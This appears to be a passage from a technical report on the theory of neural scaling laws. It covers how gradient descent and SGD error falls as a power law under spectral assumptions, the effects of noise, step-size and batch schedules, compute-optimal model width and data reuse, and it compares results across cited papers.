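The standard textbook bound on gradient descent's remaining error is useless for hard tasks. The bound is a constant times the squared distance from the starting weights to the best ones, divided by the number of steps. Velikanov and Yarotsky point out that this distance is infinite for a hard task, or enormous if the number of directions is large but finite. When they trained a fixed-feature network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, its loss fell with an exponent of only about 0.25, whereas the bound suggests at least 1.

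They also compared their condition on F(λ) with the source condition. If F(λ) is exactly λ^s, the sum in the source condition diverges at q = s − 1, though only logarithmically. The source condition then holds for every smaller q, but not for s − 1 itself, which corresponds to the true exponent. The best guarantee it can give is t^(−s)·log t, while the condition on F(λ) gives t^(−s). Nemirovsky and Polyak had proved power-law rates for gradient descent under a source condition by 1984, long before the work on neural scaling laws.

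### Proofs with random examples and explicit constants

The derivation so far uses the exact average slope at each step. Berthier and colleagues studied one-pass SGD with a constant step size. Their outcomes contain no noise, so each is an exact linear function of the features. The steps are still random, because they depend on which example comes next. For targets of finite norm, and in the notation used here, they found that the error falls with the number of examples n as

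n^(−min(s, 2 − 1/a)).

The first entry is the exponent of ordinary gradient descent. The second is a limit that comes from the randomness of the inputs. It is greater than 1 whenever a is greater than 1, so it can slow learning only on easy tasks. The upper and lower bounds have the same exponent, but the upper bound applies to the lowest expected error so far and the lower bound to the error at the latest step. Berthier and colleagues left open whether the error at the latest step also satisfies the upper bound.

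In simulations with 100,000 directions, the error followed the predicted exponent in both cases tested. With a = 1.4 and b = 3.8, ordinary gradient descent would have an exponent of 2, but the limit for SGD is 1.29. With a = 3.5 and b = 6.5, s is 1.57, which is below the limit of 1.71, so s determines the rate. Such fast rates are possible only because the outcomes are noiseless. With noisy outcomes, no method can guarantee an error that falls faster than 1/n.

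A second experiment varied the kernel but kept the target the same. The task was to learn a moderately smooth function on a circle from its values at random points, using three kernels with spectrum exponents a of 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. The target's energy falls with frequency at a rate corresponding to b = 5, so s is 4/a. The table gives the resulting exponents.

| Spectrum exponent a | s = 4/a | Limit 2 − 1/a | Exponent for SGD |
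|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 2.5 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 3.5 | 1.14 | 1.71 | 1.14 |

A kernel with slowly falling eigenvalues learns the weak directions sooner, but random sampling then limits the rate. The middle kernel, whose smoothness matches the target's, is the best compromise.

Velikanov and Yarotsky (2021), in *Universal scaling laws in the gradient descent training of neural networks*, returned to gradient flow and proved the exact long-run form of the curve, including its constant. They assume that the eigenvalues approach Λ·k^(−a) and that the total error share from the k-th direction onward approaches C·k^(−(b−1)). The excess error then approaches

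C·Γ(s + 1)·(2Λt)^(−s).

The second assumption concerns totals, so individual shares can be irregular or even zero, like those of the even frequencies in a square wave. The proof splits the sum at a direction whose index is between t^(1/(a+1)) and t^(1/a). The error remaining in the directions before this point is exponentially small. After it, neighbouring terms are so similar that an integral can replace the sum.

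The paper also derives a and b for a class of networks instead of assuming them. The networks are very wide, train in the fixed-feature regime, and consist of the same kind of units as Basri and colleagues' network, known as ReLU units. The inputs have d dimensions and a smooth distribution. The tangent kernel of such a network has a kink where its two inputs coincide, and this kink determines how fast the eigenvalues fall, giving a = 1 + 1/d. If the target jumps from one value to another across a smooth boundary, as in classification, b is also 1 + 1/d, and

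s = 1/(d + 1).

In one dimension this gives a = b = 2 and s = 1/2, as for the square wave. The output of another very wide random network of the same kind is a much smoother target, with b = 1 + 3/d and s = 3/(d + 1). Adding layers changes the constant but not the exponents.

In simulations with two and four input dimensions, the loss curves had the predicted slopes. According to the formula, halving the error on a target with a jump requires training 4 times as long in one dimension, 32 times as long in four and about 1,000 times as long in nine. These figures assume smoothly distributed inputs, and they don't establish whether measured spectra of real data and networks predict their learning curves.

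### The same exponents in other notations

Papers on this subject use the same few letters for different quantities. Lin and colleagues use a and b as defined here. *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (Paquette, Paquette and colleagues, 2024) defines the standard deviation of the j-th input as j^(−α) and its best weight as j^(−β), so the eigenvalues are j^(−2α) and the error shares are j^(−2α−2β). Its formula for the part of the loss that ordinary gradient descent would produce without a limit on model size is the same as the one above, including the Gamma function.

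The appendix to *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* also compares notation with Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan's *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), which swaps the roles of a and b. *Scaling Law for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Quadratically Parameterized Linear Regression* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) again uses α and β, but for a and b themselves. In its quadratic model, the effective weight is the square of the trained weight v, so the k-th error share is λₖvₖ⁴, with v at its best value.

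| Paper | a | b | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | a | b | (b − 1)/a |
| Paquette and colleagues | 2α | 2α + 2β | 1 + β/α − 1/(2α) |
| Bordelon and colleagues | b | a | (a − 1)/b |
| Ding and colleagues | α | β | (β − 1)/α |
| Velikanov and Yarotsky | ν | κ + 1 | κ/ν |
| Berthier and colleagues | β | β + 2δ | 1 + (2δ − 1)/β |

For example, the square wave has α = 1 and β = 0 in Paquette and colleagues' notation, but α = β = 2 in Ding and colleagues'. In the row for Ding and colleagues, s is the exponent they quote for a linear model trained on the same data. Their quadratic model can have a larger exponent.

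Papers use different terms as well as different symbols. In its comparison, *4+3 Phases* uses "source" for s/2. Lin and colleagues call a task relatively hard if b is at most a, and relatively easy if b is between a and a + 1. This report calls a task hard if b is less than a + 1. A task with a = 2 and b = 2.5 is therefore relatively easy in their terms but hard here, because it has s = 0.75 and an infinite norm.

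## Why does the noise of stochastic gradients not spoil the power law?

The formula for E(t) leaves out the noise in SGD's estimates of the gradient. In classical theory, the error from this noise grows with the number of weights. When a linear model with d weights is trained on n examples, and n is much larger than d, one-pass SGD ends with an excess error of about dσ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise in the outcomes. With σ² = 1 and 100,000 examples, going from 1,000 to 2,000 weights doubles this error from 0.01 to 0.02.

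Textbook bounds add a variance term that rises with model size to the two terms that fall. Fitted scaling laws contain no such variance term, and in the Chinchilla law a larger model always has a lower loss. Lin and colleagues call this a mystery. Their explanation is that one-pass SGD picks up noise mainly along the directions it has had time to learn, and a large model has far fewer of these directions than it has weights.

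### Label noise and sampling noise

Take the earlier example y = 2x + ε, where ε is noise of variance 0.25. A single example gives the slope estimate (w − 2)x² − εx, while the exact slope is w − 2. The estimate is therefore off by

(w − 2)(x² − 1) − εx.

The first part is sampling noise, which arises because one input is not representative of all inputs. The second part is label noise, which comes from the outcome. If x is Gaussian, their variances are 2(w − 2)² and 0.25. At w = 0, the variance of the sampling noise is 32 times that of the label noise. At w = 2, the sampling noise is zero, while the label noise is unchanged.

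Sampling noise fades as the model learns, so the error can still follow a power law all the way to zero. Berthier and colleagues studied this case, in which the outcomes have no noise. Label noise persists, so with a constant step size of 0.1, the weight keeps fluctuating around 2 and the expected excess error never falls below about 0.015. Halving the step size lowers this floor to about 0.007.

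With many directions, both kinds of noise are weaker along those in which the inputs vary less. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* that the variance of the slope estimate along direction k equals λₖ times the sum of the excess error and σ², to within constant factors. Each step therefore adds little noise along weak directions, although that noise also decays slowly.

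### The effective dimension

Zou, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Benign Overfitting of Constant-Stepsize SGD for Linear Regression*, worked out how much of this noise ends up in the predictor. They run one-pass SGD with a constant step size η (γ in most of these papers) and use the average of the weights over all steps, which smooths out much of the movement around the best weights. To isolate label noise, suppose training starts at the best weights. Along direction k, label noise then adds an error of at most about

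(σ²/n) · (1 − (1 − ηλₖ)ⁿ)².

The expression in the outer brackets is the early-stopping filter again, now applied to the noise. A fully learned direction still costs σ²/n, but a direction with an eigenvalue far below 1/(ηn) costs only (σ²/n)(ηnλₖ)². Adding up all directions gives

variance ≈ σ² · (k*/n + nη² · Σ λₖ²),

where k* is the number of eigenvalues of at least 1/(ηn) and the sum runs over the remaining directions. Zou and colleagues call k* the effective dimension.

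For example, with eigenvalues 1/k², a million examples and η = 0.1, the threshold 1/(ηn) is 0.00001 and k* is 316. The weaker directions together add a third as much variance as the first 316. The total variance is about 0.0004σ², whether the model has ten thousand weights or a billion. The classical formula gives 0.01σ² for ten thousand weights, more than 20 times as much.

Sampling noise contributes a similar term, but with σ² replaced by a quantity that shrinks as n grows. This quantity is proportional to the sum of the squared initial distance from the best weights along the k* strong directions, divided by ηn, and the initial error along the weak directions. If every best weight in the example is 1 and training starts from zero, the sum is about 0.006. When label noise has constant strength, sampling noise therefore soon adds less error than label noise does.

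Zou and colleagues also proved a lower bound of the same form for Gaussian inputs and at least 500 examples. The two bounds differ only by constant factors, though large ones, so the effective dimension is a property of SGD and not just an artifact of the proof.

One-pass SGD keeps the variance low by learning the strong directions first and stopping before it has learned the weak ones. A preference for small final weights would not have the same effect. With noisy outcomes and eigenvalues k^(−a), where a is above 1, the excess error of one-pass SGD goes to zero as the data grow, but the excess error of the smallest-norm perfect fit does not. Both methods favour small weights, but the perfect fit has to reproduce the noise in every training outcome.

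### A scaling law that includes the noise

Lin and colleagues added model size to this analysis. Their model doesn't see the inputs themselves. It sees M random weighted sums of them, called a sketch, and trains one weight for each sum. The theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The inputs are Gaussian, with eigenvalues k^(−a) for some a above 1.
- The outcomes are a linear function of the inputs plus noise of constant variance.
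- The best weights are random and uncorrelated, with the same average square along every direction. This is an isotropic prior, and it makes b equal to a.
- The step size starts at η, which must be below some constant, and halves after every n/log₂ n steps.

With about a million examples, the schedule has 20 stages of roughly 52,000 steps each. Most of the learning happens in the first few stages, so the formulas use the effective number of examples, m = n/log₂ n, instead of n. For almost all random sketches, the expected test error is σ² plus three terms, given here up to constant factors.

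| Term | Size | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation | M^(−(a−1)) | Parts of the target that no model of this size can represent |
| Bias | (ηm)^(−(a−1)/a) | Directions that gradient descent has not yet learned |
| Variance | σ² · min(M, (ηm)^(1/a))/m | Noise that the weights have picked up |

The bias is the error of ordinary gradient descent, with s = (a − 1)/a because b = a. Its formula applies when the model is wide enough to contain the directions that training can reach. In narrower models, the bias is at most of the same order as the approximation error.

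The variance does rise with model size at first, as in the classical theory. It stops rising when M reaches (ηm)^(1/a), the effective dimension. Beyond this point, dividing the variance by the bias gives

σ² · (ηm)^(1/a)/m ÷ (ηm)^(−(a−1)/a) = ησ².

Below this point, M^a is less than ηm, so the variance σ²M/m is less than ησ² times the approximation error. So the variance is never more than about ησ² times the larger of the other two terms, and the sum looks like a scaling law without a variance term.

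Lin and colleagues' abstract says the variance is "dominated by the other errors", but the main text calls it "of strict higher order", which would mean that it shrinks faster than the other errors. The stronger claim is true when model size is the bottleneck. But if the model is wide enough and η is constant, the ratio of variance to bias stays near ησ² however much data there is. The noise then raises the constant in front of the power law without changing the exponent, so the abstract's wording is safer.

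Their simulations used σ = 1 and η = 0.1. They averaged the test error over 1,000 random targets and sketches, then fitted the Chinchilla formula to it using Hoffmann and colleagues' method.

| a | Model-size exponent, predicted | Model-size exponent, fitted | Data exponent, predicted | Data exponent, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

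The data exponents refer to the effective number of examples. The agreement is closer than the theorem guarantees, since the theorem only keeps the error between two multiples of the predicted law, and a curve could vary between them. But the simulated data satisfy all the assumptions, so the test provides no evidence about real data.

### When label noise sets the exponent

The ratio of variance to bias is constant only when b equals a, as it does under the isotropic prior. For other targets, the bias falls as (ηm)^(−s). The variance doesn't depend on the target, and in a wide model with constant η it falls with exponent 1 − 1/a. The variance therefore falls faster than the bias if s is below 1 − 1/a, or equivalently if b is below a, and more slowly if b is above a.

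Lin and colleagues cover these cases in a second theorem, which replaces the isotropic prior with error shares k^(−b) for b between 1 and a + 1. If b is above a and η stays constant, the variance eventually dominates, and the error falls with the exponent 1 − 1/a no matter how easy the target is. A smaller initial step size helps because it lowers the effective dimension. Setting (ηm)^(−s) equal to (ηm)^(1/a)/m gives ηm = m^(a/b), so the best η shrinks as m^(a/b − 1). The error then falls as m^(−(b−1)/b).

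The table gives the power-law exponents in the amount of data for a = 2 and a wide model, ignoring logarithms. The last column gives a classical limit on what any method can guarantee for such targets and spectra when the outcomes are noisy.

| b | Without noise (s) | With noise, η fixed | With noise, η tuned | Limit for any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
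| 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

For b = 2.5, a hundred times more data reduces the error by a factor of 32 without noise, 16 with noise and a tuned step size, and 10 with noise and a fixed step size. The error follows a power law in all three cases, but the exponent is s only without noise. The tuned exponent (b − 1)/b doesn't depend on a, so we can't always infer how fast the eigenvalues fall from a measured data exponent.

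For b = 1.5, SGD is limited by training time rather than by noise. One pass over the data allows only n steps, and stability limits their size, so the pass ends before SGD has extracted all the information in the examples.

### How noise fades during training

Lin and colleagues analysed one particular schedule of step sizes. The functional scaling law of Li, Chen and colleagues covers schedules in general and predicts the whole loss curve. It measures training time t as the sum of the step sizes so far. Up to constant factors, and in a continuous-time approximation of SGD, the excess error is

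M^(−(b−1)) + t^(−s) + Σⱼ K(t − tⱼ) · (tⱼ^(−s) + σ²) · ηⱼ²/Bⱼ.

The first two terms are the approximation error and the bias. The sum runs over all past steps j, where ηⱼ is the step size, Bⱼ the batch size and tⱼ the training time at that step. Each step adds sampling noise in proportion to the remaining error tⱼ^(−s), and label noise in proportion to σ². The forgetting kernel K gives the fraction of this noise that still affects the error after further training.

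K is itself a power law, for the same reason as the learning curve. The noise from one step has a variance proportional to λₖ along direction k, which adds an error proportional to λₖ². Training then removes it like any other error along that direction, so after a further time τ the remainder is

K(τ) ≈ Σ λₖ² · exp(−2λₖτ).

This is the sum for E(t) with error shares k^(−2a), so its exponent is (2a − 1)/a, or 2 − 1/a. The exponent in Berthier and colleagues' noiseless problem cannot exceed this value, because the early steps add a lot of sampling noise while the error is still large, and this noise fades no faster than τ^(−(2 − 1/a)).

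If the step size and batch size are constant, new label noise enters as fast as the old fades, and its contribution to the error settles at about ησ²/B. The learning curve follows a power law until it reaches this floor and then flattens. A smaller η lowers the floor but also slows learning. The final error falls with exponent s/(s + 1) with the best constant η for each amount of data and no weight averaging. For a = b = 2 this exponent is 1/3, compared with 1/2 for Lin and colleagues' decaying steps, so a hundred times more data reduces the error by a factor of 4.6 instead of 10. Noise damages the power law unless it is reduced, usually by decaying the step size.

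### The best time to shrink the steps

Smaller steps inject less noise, but they also add less training time, which the model needs to learn the target and to forget old noise. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the schedule with the lowest final error. If b is above a, the step size should fall from the start, in proportion to (1 − j/n)^(2a−1) at step j of n. The best initial step size shrinks as n^(a/b − 1), the same rate as in Lin and colleagues' theorem. If b is below a, the step size should stay at the largest stable value for most of the run and fall only near the end. For a = 2 and b = 1.5, the fraction of the run spent in this final phase is proportional to n^(−1/6), so it halves when the data grow 64-fold.

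The second schedule resembles warmup-stable-decay, which many language-model developers use. Warmup-stable-decay briefly raises the step size, holds it constant for most of training, and then lowers it quickly. In the theory, this kind of schedule suits targets with much of their error in weak directions, where training time is the scarcer resource.

How fast the step size decays at the end of training matters more than the exact shape of the decay. Suppose the step size approaches zero as (1 − j/n)^p. If p is above a − 1, tuning the initial step size is enough to reach the best exponent. If p is below a − 1, noise from the last steps dominates, and the exponent gets worse for easy enough targets. In a simulated problem with a = b = 5, the best exponent is 0.8. The cosine schedule, for which p is 2, should reach only 0.71, and the average of 500 runs followed that slower power law. The exponent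 of a learning curve can therefore depend on the schedule as well as on the data and the target.

Li, Wang and colleagues also proved that a decreasing schedule has to be set for the length of the run. If the schedule's shape is fixed in absolute steps, the exponent can't exceed s/(s + 1), even if its overall scale is tuned separately for each n. This gives a theoretical reason for Hoffmann and colleagues' warning that the data law can't be read from the time curve of one run. For a = b = 2, the error along a single long run with such a schedule falls with an exponent of at most 1/3, while the final errors of runs with schedules set for their own lengths can fall with an exponent of 1/2.

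Two small experiments with neural networks agree with the predicted effect of task difficulty. On a set of images with 100 classes, accuracy was highest when the decay took up the last 40% of the steps after warmup. When the task was only to separate animals from everything else in the same images, accuracy was highest when the decay began as soon as warmup ended. Two-layer networks learning a function on a circle showed the same pattern. The image results are averages over only three runs per setting, and the experiments compare easier and harder tasks without measuring a or b.

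Li, Chen and colleagues trained language models with 400 million and 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, using three schedules. They fitted the functional scaling law to the loss curve from one schedule, and it accurately predicted the curves from the other two. For another model with 1 billion parameters, they used the fitted law to compute a new schedule, which reached a lower final loss than all three originals. These results support the form of the law and its account of noise that enters and fades. They don't show that a measured spectrum would give the right exponents, because the constants came from fitting loss curves.

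### Larger batches instead of smaller steps

Averaging over a batch of B examples divides the noise variance by B. Two steps of size η/2 with batch size B move the weights about as far as one step of size η with batch size 2B, and both use 2B examples. They also inject the same noise, since 2 · (η/2)²/B = η²/(2B). In *Seesaw*, Meterez, Morwani and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this for linear regression with noisy outcomes. Halving the step size at certain points gives the same error, up to a constant factor, as doubling the batch size at those points instead, provided that the total error is already within a constant multiple of σ² at the first change. Doubling the batch size takes fewer steps, which saves time because computers can process the examples in a batch in parallel.

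*Scaling Laws for Dynamic Mini-Batch SGD in Sketched Linear Regression* (Chen, Zhou and Zhou, 2026) extends Lin and colleagues' model to batch sizes that change during training. For a fixed number of steps, the batch sizes affect only the variance. Later batches usually matter more because less training remains to remove their noise. The best batch size at each step is proportional to the square root of that step's influence on the final error, so two schedules with the same average batch size can produce different final errors.

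*Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the functional scaling law to find the best batch-size schedule for a constant step size. This schedule reaches the same exponents as the best step-size schedules, with similar timing. If b is above a, the batch size should grow throughout training. If b is below a, it should stay small for most of the run, which allows more steps with the same data, and grow only near the end.

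Increasing the batch size late in training works because the effect of old noise decays quickly. Suppose one run switches from small to large batches at time t, and another has used large batches from the start. At time t, both have learned the target equally well and differ only in accumulated noise. This difference shrinks as τ^(−(1 − 1/a)), where τ is the time since the switch. The first run catches up after a time of order t^(s/(1 − 1/a)), which is much shorter than t if b is below a. For example, with a = 2, s = 0.25 and t = 10,000, the catch-up time is of order 100.

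Wang and colleagues observed this catch-up in language models with up to 1.1 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. After each increase in batch size, the loss quickly fell to the curve of a run that had used the larger batch throughout. Of the switching points they compared, switching after about 70% of the tokens gave the lowest final loss. They also found that the best length of the large-batch phase grows as a power of the number of training tokens, as predicted, but they tested this only over a fourfold range, from 1.3 to 5 billion tokens.

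Larger batches can't always replace smaller steps. Language models usually train with optimisers that rescale each step by the recent size of the gradients. For a simplified optimiser of this type, Meterez and colleagues divide the step size by √2 and double the batch size wherever a schedule would halve the step size. In models of 150 to 600 million parameters, this took about 36% fewer steps than a cosine schedule and nearly matched its final losses. But when the batches were already so large that noise no longer made up most of the gradient estimate, no tested increase in batch size matched the cosine schedule. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) extends the functional scaling law to a related optimiser, which uses only the sign of each gradient component.

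## How do model size, repeated data, compute and the optimiser change the curve?

A larger model can represent more directions, but with a fixed amount of compute it trains for fewer steps. *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* works out the best balance between model size and training steps for a linear model of adjustable width. That balance depends on which of four kinds of error dominate.

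### A linear model of adjustable width

The model has power-law random features. Each input x is a long list of independent Gaussian numbers, the kth with variance k^(−a). The outcome is a fixed, noiseless linear function of x with error shares k^(−b). As in the sketched model that Lin and colleagues analysed in 2024, the model receives x only as N random mixtures of its components and trains one weight for each mixture. N is therefore both the model's width and its number of weights. One-pass SGD trains the weights with a constant step size η.

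Hidden units in a neural network usually apply a nonlinear function to such mixtures. In *Power Law Covariance Is Great*, Paquette (2025) presents a theorem for the case where this function is a whole-number power. If a is above 1, the eigenvalues still fall as k^(−a), apart from constants and powers of log k. The theorem doesn't cover the error shares.

### How past noise feeds back into the loss

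With one example per step, each SGD step multiplies the expected squared weight error along a direction with eigenvalue λ by 1 − 2ηλ + 2η²λ². It then adds sampling noise equal to η²λE, which is proportional to the current loss E.

Summing over all directions and all past steps gives the loss after t steps:

E(t) = F(t) + Σᵣ K(t − 1 − r)·E(r),

where r runs over the steps from 0 to t − 1. F(t) is essentially the loss that gradient descent would reach without noise. K(τ) is a version of the forgetting kernel in the functional scaling law, here per unit of loss at the time of the step:

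K(τ) = η² · Σₖ λₖ²(1 − 2ηλₖ + 2η²λₖ²)^τ.

The equation for E(t) is a Volterra equation, one in which a quantity depends on a weighted sum of its own past values.

For example, in a very wide model with eigenvalues 1/k² and η = 0.1, the values of K add up to about 0.09, so one unit of loss at a given step causes about 0.09 units of further loss, spread over all later steps. That further loss causes more noise in turn, and the total added is about 10% of the original unit. If the values of K added up to 1 or more, each unit of loss would cause at least one more, and the loss would not stay bounded. When η is small, the sum is roughly η/2 times the sum of the eigenvalues, so keeping it below 1 limits the step size.

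If η is at most half of its limit, the equation gives a loss of F(t) + K(t)/η, up to constant factors. The second term is the fading effect of noise from early training, when the loss was largest.

### The four parts of the loss

F(t) has three parts, so the loss has four. The table gives their sizes, up to constant factors, for a > 1 and a constant step size.

| Part | Size | Origin |
|---|---|---|
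| Floor | N^(−as) if s < 1, N^(−a) if s > 1 | Parts of the target that a model of width N cannot represent |
| Aligned directions | t^(−s) | Directions that gradient descent has not yet learned |
| Distorted directions | N^(−1)·t^(−(1−1/a)), only if s > 1 | Parts of strong directions that the random mixing spreads over weak ones |
| SGD noise | t^(−(2−1/a)) | Remaining effect of early sampling noise |

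The aligned part is the sum over learning speeds derived earlier. For a hard task, the floor is the error in the directions beyond the N-th, because *as* = *b* − 1.

The distorted part comes from the random mixing. Two perpendicular directions of the input usually overlap slightly after the mixing, with a squared overlap of about 1/N. A small share of the target's strong directions therefore ends up along directions that the model learns slowly. With S for the squared norm of the best weights, the distorted part approaches

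(S/N) · (Γ(1 − 1/a)/a) · (2ηt)^(−(1−1/a)).

This is S/N times the formula for E(t) with b = a, so the displaced error behaves like the error on a target with equal weights along all directions. On hard tasks, S is infinite and no separate distorted part appears.

Suppose a = 2, b = 3.5 and N = 1,000, so that s is 1.25. The aligned part is larger than the distorted part until ηt reaches about 570. Until then, quadrupling the training divides the loss by almost 6. Afterwards, quadrupling it only halves the loss, until the curve approaches its floor when ηt is on the order of a million. A learning curve can therefore have two straight sections with different slopes even though the data and target stay the same.

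The phases in the paper's title are regions of a and b in which different parts matter. For a above 1, s alone determines the phase at a given a:

- In Phase I, s is below 1. The loss consists of the aligned part and the floor, and the noise never dominates.
- In Phase II, s is between 1 and 2 − 1/a. The distorted part dominates after the aligned part and before the floor.
- In Phase III, s is above 2 − 1/a. The aligned part falls so fast that SGD noise replaces it as the main error before the distorted part takes over.

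The boundary between Phases II and III is the limit that Berthier and colleagues found for one-pass SGD without label noise.

Phase IV covers easy tasks with a between 1/2 and 1. The sum of the eigenvalues then grows with the number of inputs, so the step size has to shrink as the problem grows. The distorted part is negligible, but the noise is important. The "+3" in the title refers to the subphases of Phases I and IV.

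### Dividing compute between width and training

One step updates N weights, so t steps cost about C = N·t operations, ignoring constants. For a hard task with a above 1, the loss is roughly

t^(−s) + N^(−as).

As in the Chinchilla law, the two terms shrink in proportion to each other at the best split, so t = N^a up to a constant. Then C = N^(1+a), which gives

N = C^(1/(1+a)), t = C^(a/(1+a)) and a loss of C^(−as/(1+a)).

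Training for t steps learns about the first t^(1/a) directions, and the model can represent about N. The best split of compute between model size and training steps makes these numbers equal, so training ends at about the point when the model has learned the last direction it can represent. The split depends only on a, because the target affects both terms in the loss in the same way.

With a = b = 2, the best width grows as C^(1/3). Given 1,000 times more compute, the best model is 10 times as wide and trained for 100 times as many steps, which reduces the loss by a factor of 10. If width and steps both grew by a factor of 32 instead, the loss would fall by a factor of only about 5.6, because training time would be the bottleneck.

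On easy tasks, the best run stops before it reaches the floor.

| Phase (a > 1) | Parts that balance | Best width | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Aligned and floor | C^(1/(a+1)) | C^(−(b−1)/(a+1)) |
| II | Aligned and distorted | C^((b−a)/b) | C^(−(b−1)/b) |
| III | Noise and distorted | C^(1/2) | C^(−(1−1/(2a))) |

In Phases II and III, using compute to train a wider model reduces the loss more than using it to learn the distorted directions. For a = 2 and b = 3.5, the loss exponent is 0.71 if training stops at the start of the distorted stage, and 0.67 if every model is trained down to its loss floor.

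The best width is also proportional to C^(1/2) in large regions where a is below 1. For hard tasks in these regions, this is because the step size η must shrink as N^(−(1−a)) when the number of inputs grows with N. Training still needs ηt = N^a to reach the last direction, which now takes about N steps. Width and steps should therefore grow in proportion, whatever the exact values of a and b.

Hoffmann and colleagues recommended the same equal split for language models. *4+3 Phases* presents the agreement as a sign of universal behaviour, but an equal split is weak evidence for any particular phase, and the size of the exponent is more informative. The refitted Chinchilla law has a compute exponent of 0.18. In Phase III the exponent is always above 0.5, and in the part of Phase IV with an equal split it is at least 0.29. An equal split and an exponent of 0.18 can occur together only on hard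 tasks with *a* below 1, and only if *b* is about 1.36. This comparison is loose because it applies results for a linear model with squared loss to transformers trained with cross-entropy.

### Measured exponents and slow convergence

The formulas describe a deterministic approximation in which a fixed equation replaces the random mixing matrix. The paper does not prove that the approximation captures the random model, but its simulations agree closely with the formulas. For an easy task on the boundary between Phases II and III (a = 1.4, b = 2.8), SGD runs at widths from 200 to 12,800 gave a compute exponent of 0.648, compared with a predicted 0.643. The exponent for the best width was 0.508 or 0.525, depending on the fitting method, compared with a predicted 0.5. Across 32 combinations of a and b, the measured loss exponents generally agreed well with the theory, and the width exponents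 somewhat less well.

Width exponents are harder to measure because the estimates depend strongly on the range of compute used in the fit. For a = 1 and b = 2.4, the theoretical value is 0.5, but narrowing the range raised the estimate from 0.51 to 0.58.

Some of the discrepancy arises because the exponents change with compute. The appendix to *4+3 Phases* solves the loss equation numerically, without any randomness, and measures the local slope of the best-loss curve as compute grows a thousandfold. In one case, the loss exponent falls from 0.440 to 0.413 and the width exponent rises from 0.450 to 0.575. A single fit to the whole range gives 0.42 and 0.52, which hides these changes. The exponents are still changing at the largest sizes reachable in a day on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

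As a rule of thumb, the loss exponent is within about 0.05 of its final value at widths above 1,000, but convergence can be much slower near the boundaries between phases. For language models, which have an exponent of 0.18, an error of 0.05 would be more than a quarter of the exponent. A good straight-line fit over a few powers of ten therefore doesn't establish that the exponent has reached its final value.

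### Reusing examples

Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025), in *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*, let SGD draw t times at random from a fixed set of n examples. The other assumptions match those of the 2024 theorem, including noisy outcomes and a step size that halves at intervals. Apart from constants and logarithms, the excess error has three main terms:

N^(−(b−1)) + (ηt)^(−(b−1)/a) + σ²·min(N, (ηt)^(1/a))/n.

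The first two terms, the floor and the unlearned directions, don't depend on n. As long as they dominate, a repeated example is as useful as a new one. The third term, the variance from label noise, grows as the model learns more directions. Another term comes from the random order of the draws, but it is no larger than the others when b is at most a and training stops in time.

In a wide model, the variance overtakes the unlearned error when ηt exceeds about n^(a/b). If b is below a, this takes more than one pass. The number of useful passes then grows as n^(a/b − 1), and the final error falls as n^(−(b−1)/b) instead of n^(−(b−1)/a). The table shows the sizes for a = 2, b = 1.5 and a million examples, with σ and all constants set to 1.

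| Passes | Unlearned error | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.032 | 0.001 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.100 | 0.103 |

After one pass, most of the error comes from too little training, but after 10,000 passes, most of it comes from overfitting. With 64 million examples, the best number of passes would be about 400 instead of 100. The exponent in the number of examples rises from 0.25 to 0.33, the classical limit for such problems. Simulations with the same a and b gave exponents close to both values.

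A small fixed number of passes over the data is therefore nearly as good as the same number of steps on new data. Lin and colleagues connect this with a 2023 experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues, in which up to four passes over a language model's training data were almost as useful as new data.

Reusing examples reduces the number of distinct examples needed to reach the best loss for a given amount of compute C from C^(a/(a+1)) to C^(b/(a+1)). For a = 2, b = 1.5 and C = 10^12, the number falls from about 100 million to about 1 million. Reuse doesn't improve the best loss itself, because a step on a repeated example takes as much compute as a step on a new one.

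If b lies between a and a + 1, the error after one pass with a tuned step size already falls as n^(−(b−1)/b), so repeating the data can't improve the exponent.

### When to stop training on a fixed data set

In *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026) studied overfitting caused by a different kind of noise. Their model has noiseless outcomes, but random noise of variance v per unit of time disturbs the weights as gradient flow trains them on n examples. The eigenvalues fall as k^(−a), and the best weights are equally large in all directions, so b equals a.

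With a finite training set, the sampled covariance differs from the true one. This difference couples the directions, so they don't learn independently. Kramp and colleagues used methods from statistical physics to replace the coupled equations with a separate equation for each direction. Each equation has a memory term and a random force whose strength depends on the errors along all directions. The coupling slows learning, so the bias (the systematic part of the error) falls more slowly than the simple sum of exponentials. The variance (the random part) grows as the weights accumulate noise.

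In the limit of many examples and features, the test error is lowest at time

t* = (1 − 1/a)/v.

For a = 1.5, the best training time is 1/(3v), so doubling the noise v halves it. Simulations with 100 examples and 100 features agreed with this relation.

The formula contains neither n nor the model size, partly because of how the paper measures time. Its training loss adds up the errors on all examples instead of averaging them, so the weights move n times as fast. For an averaged loss, the best training time is n·t*, which is proportional to n. This agrees with the rule for repeated examples, where the best ηt is n^(a/b), or n when b equals a.

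If training stops at t*, the error still falls as a power of n, with exponent 1 − 1/a, apart from a correction for finite model size. If training continues, accumulated noise can hide this power law. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, limits the late rise in error but hardly changes the lowest error or when it occurs. The penalty acts mainly on weak directions, which cause most of the noise that accumulates late in training.

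### Does the exponent belong to the problem or the algorithm?

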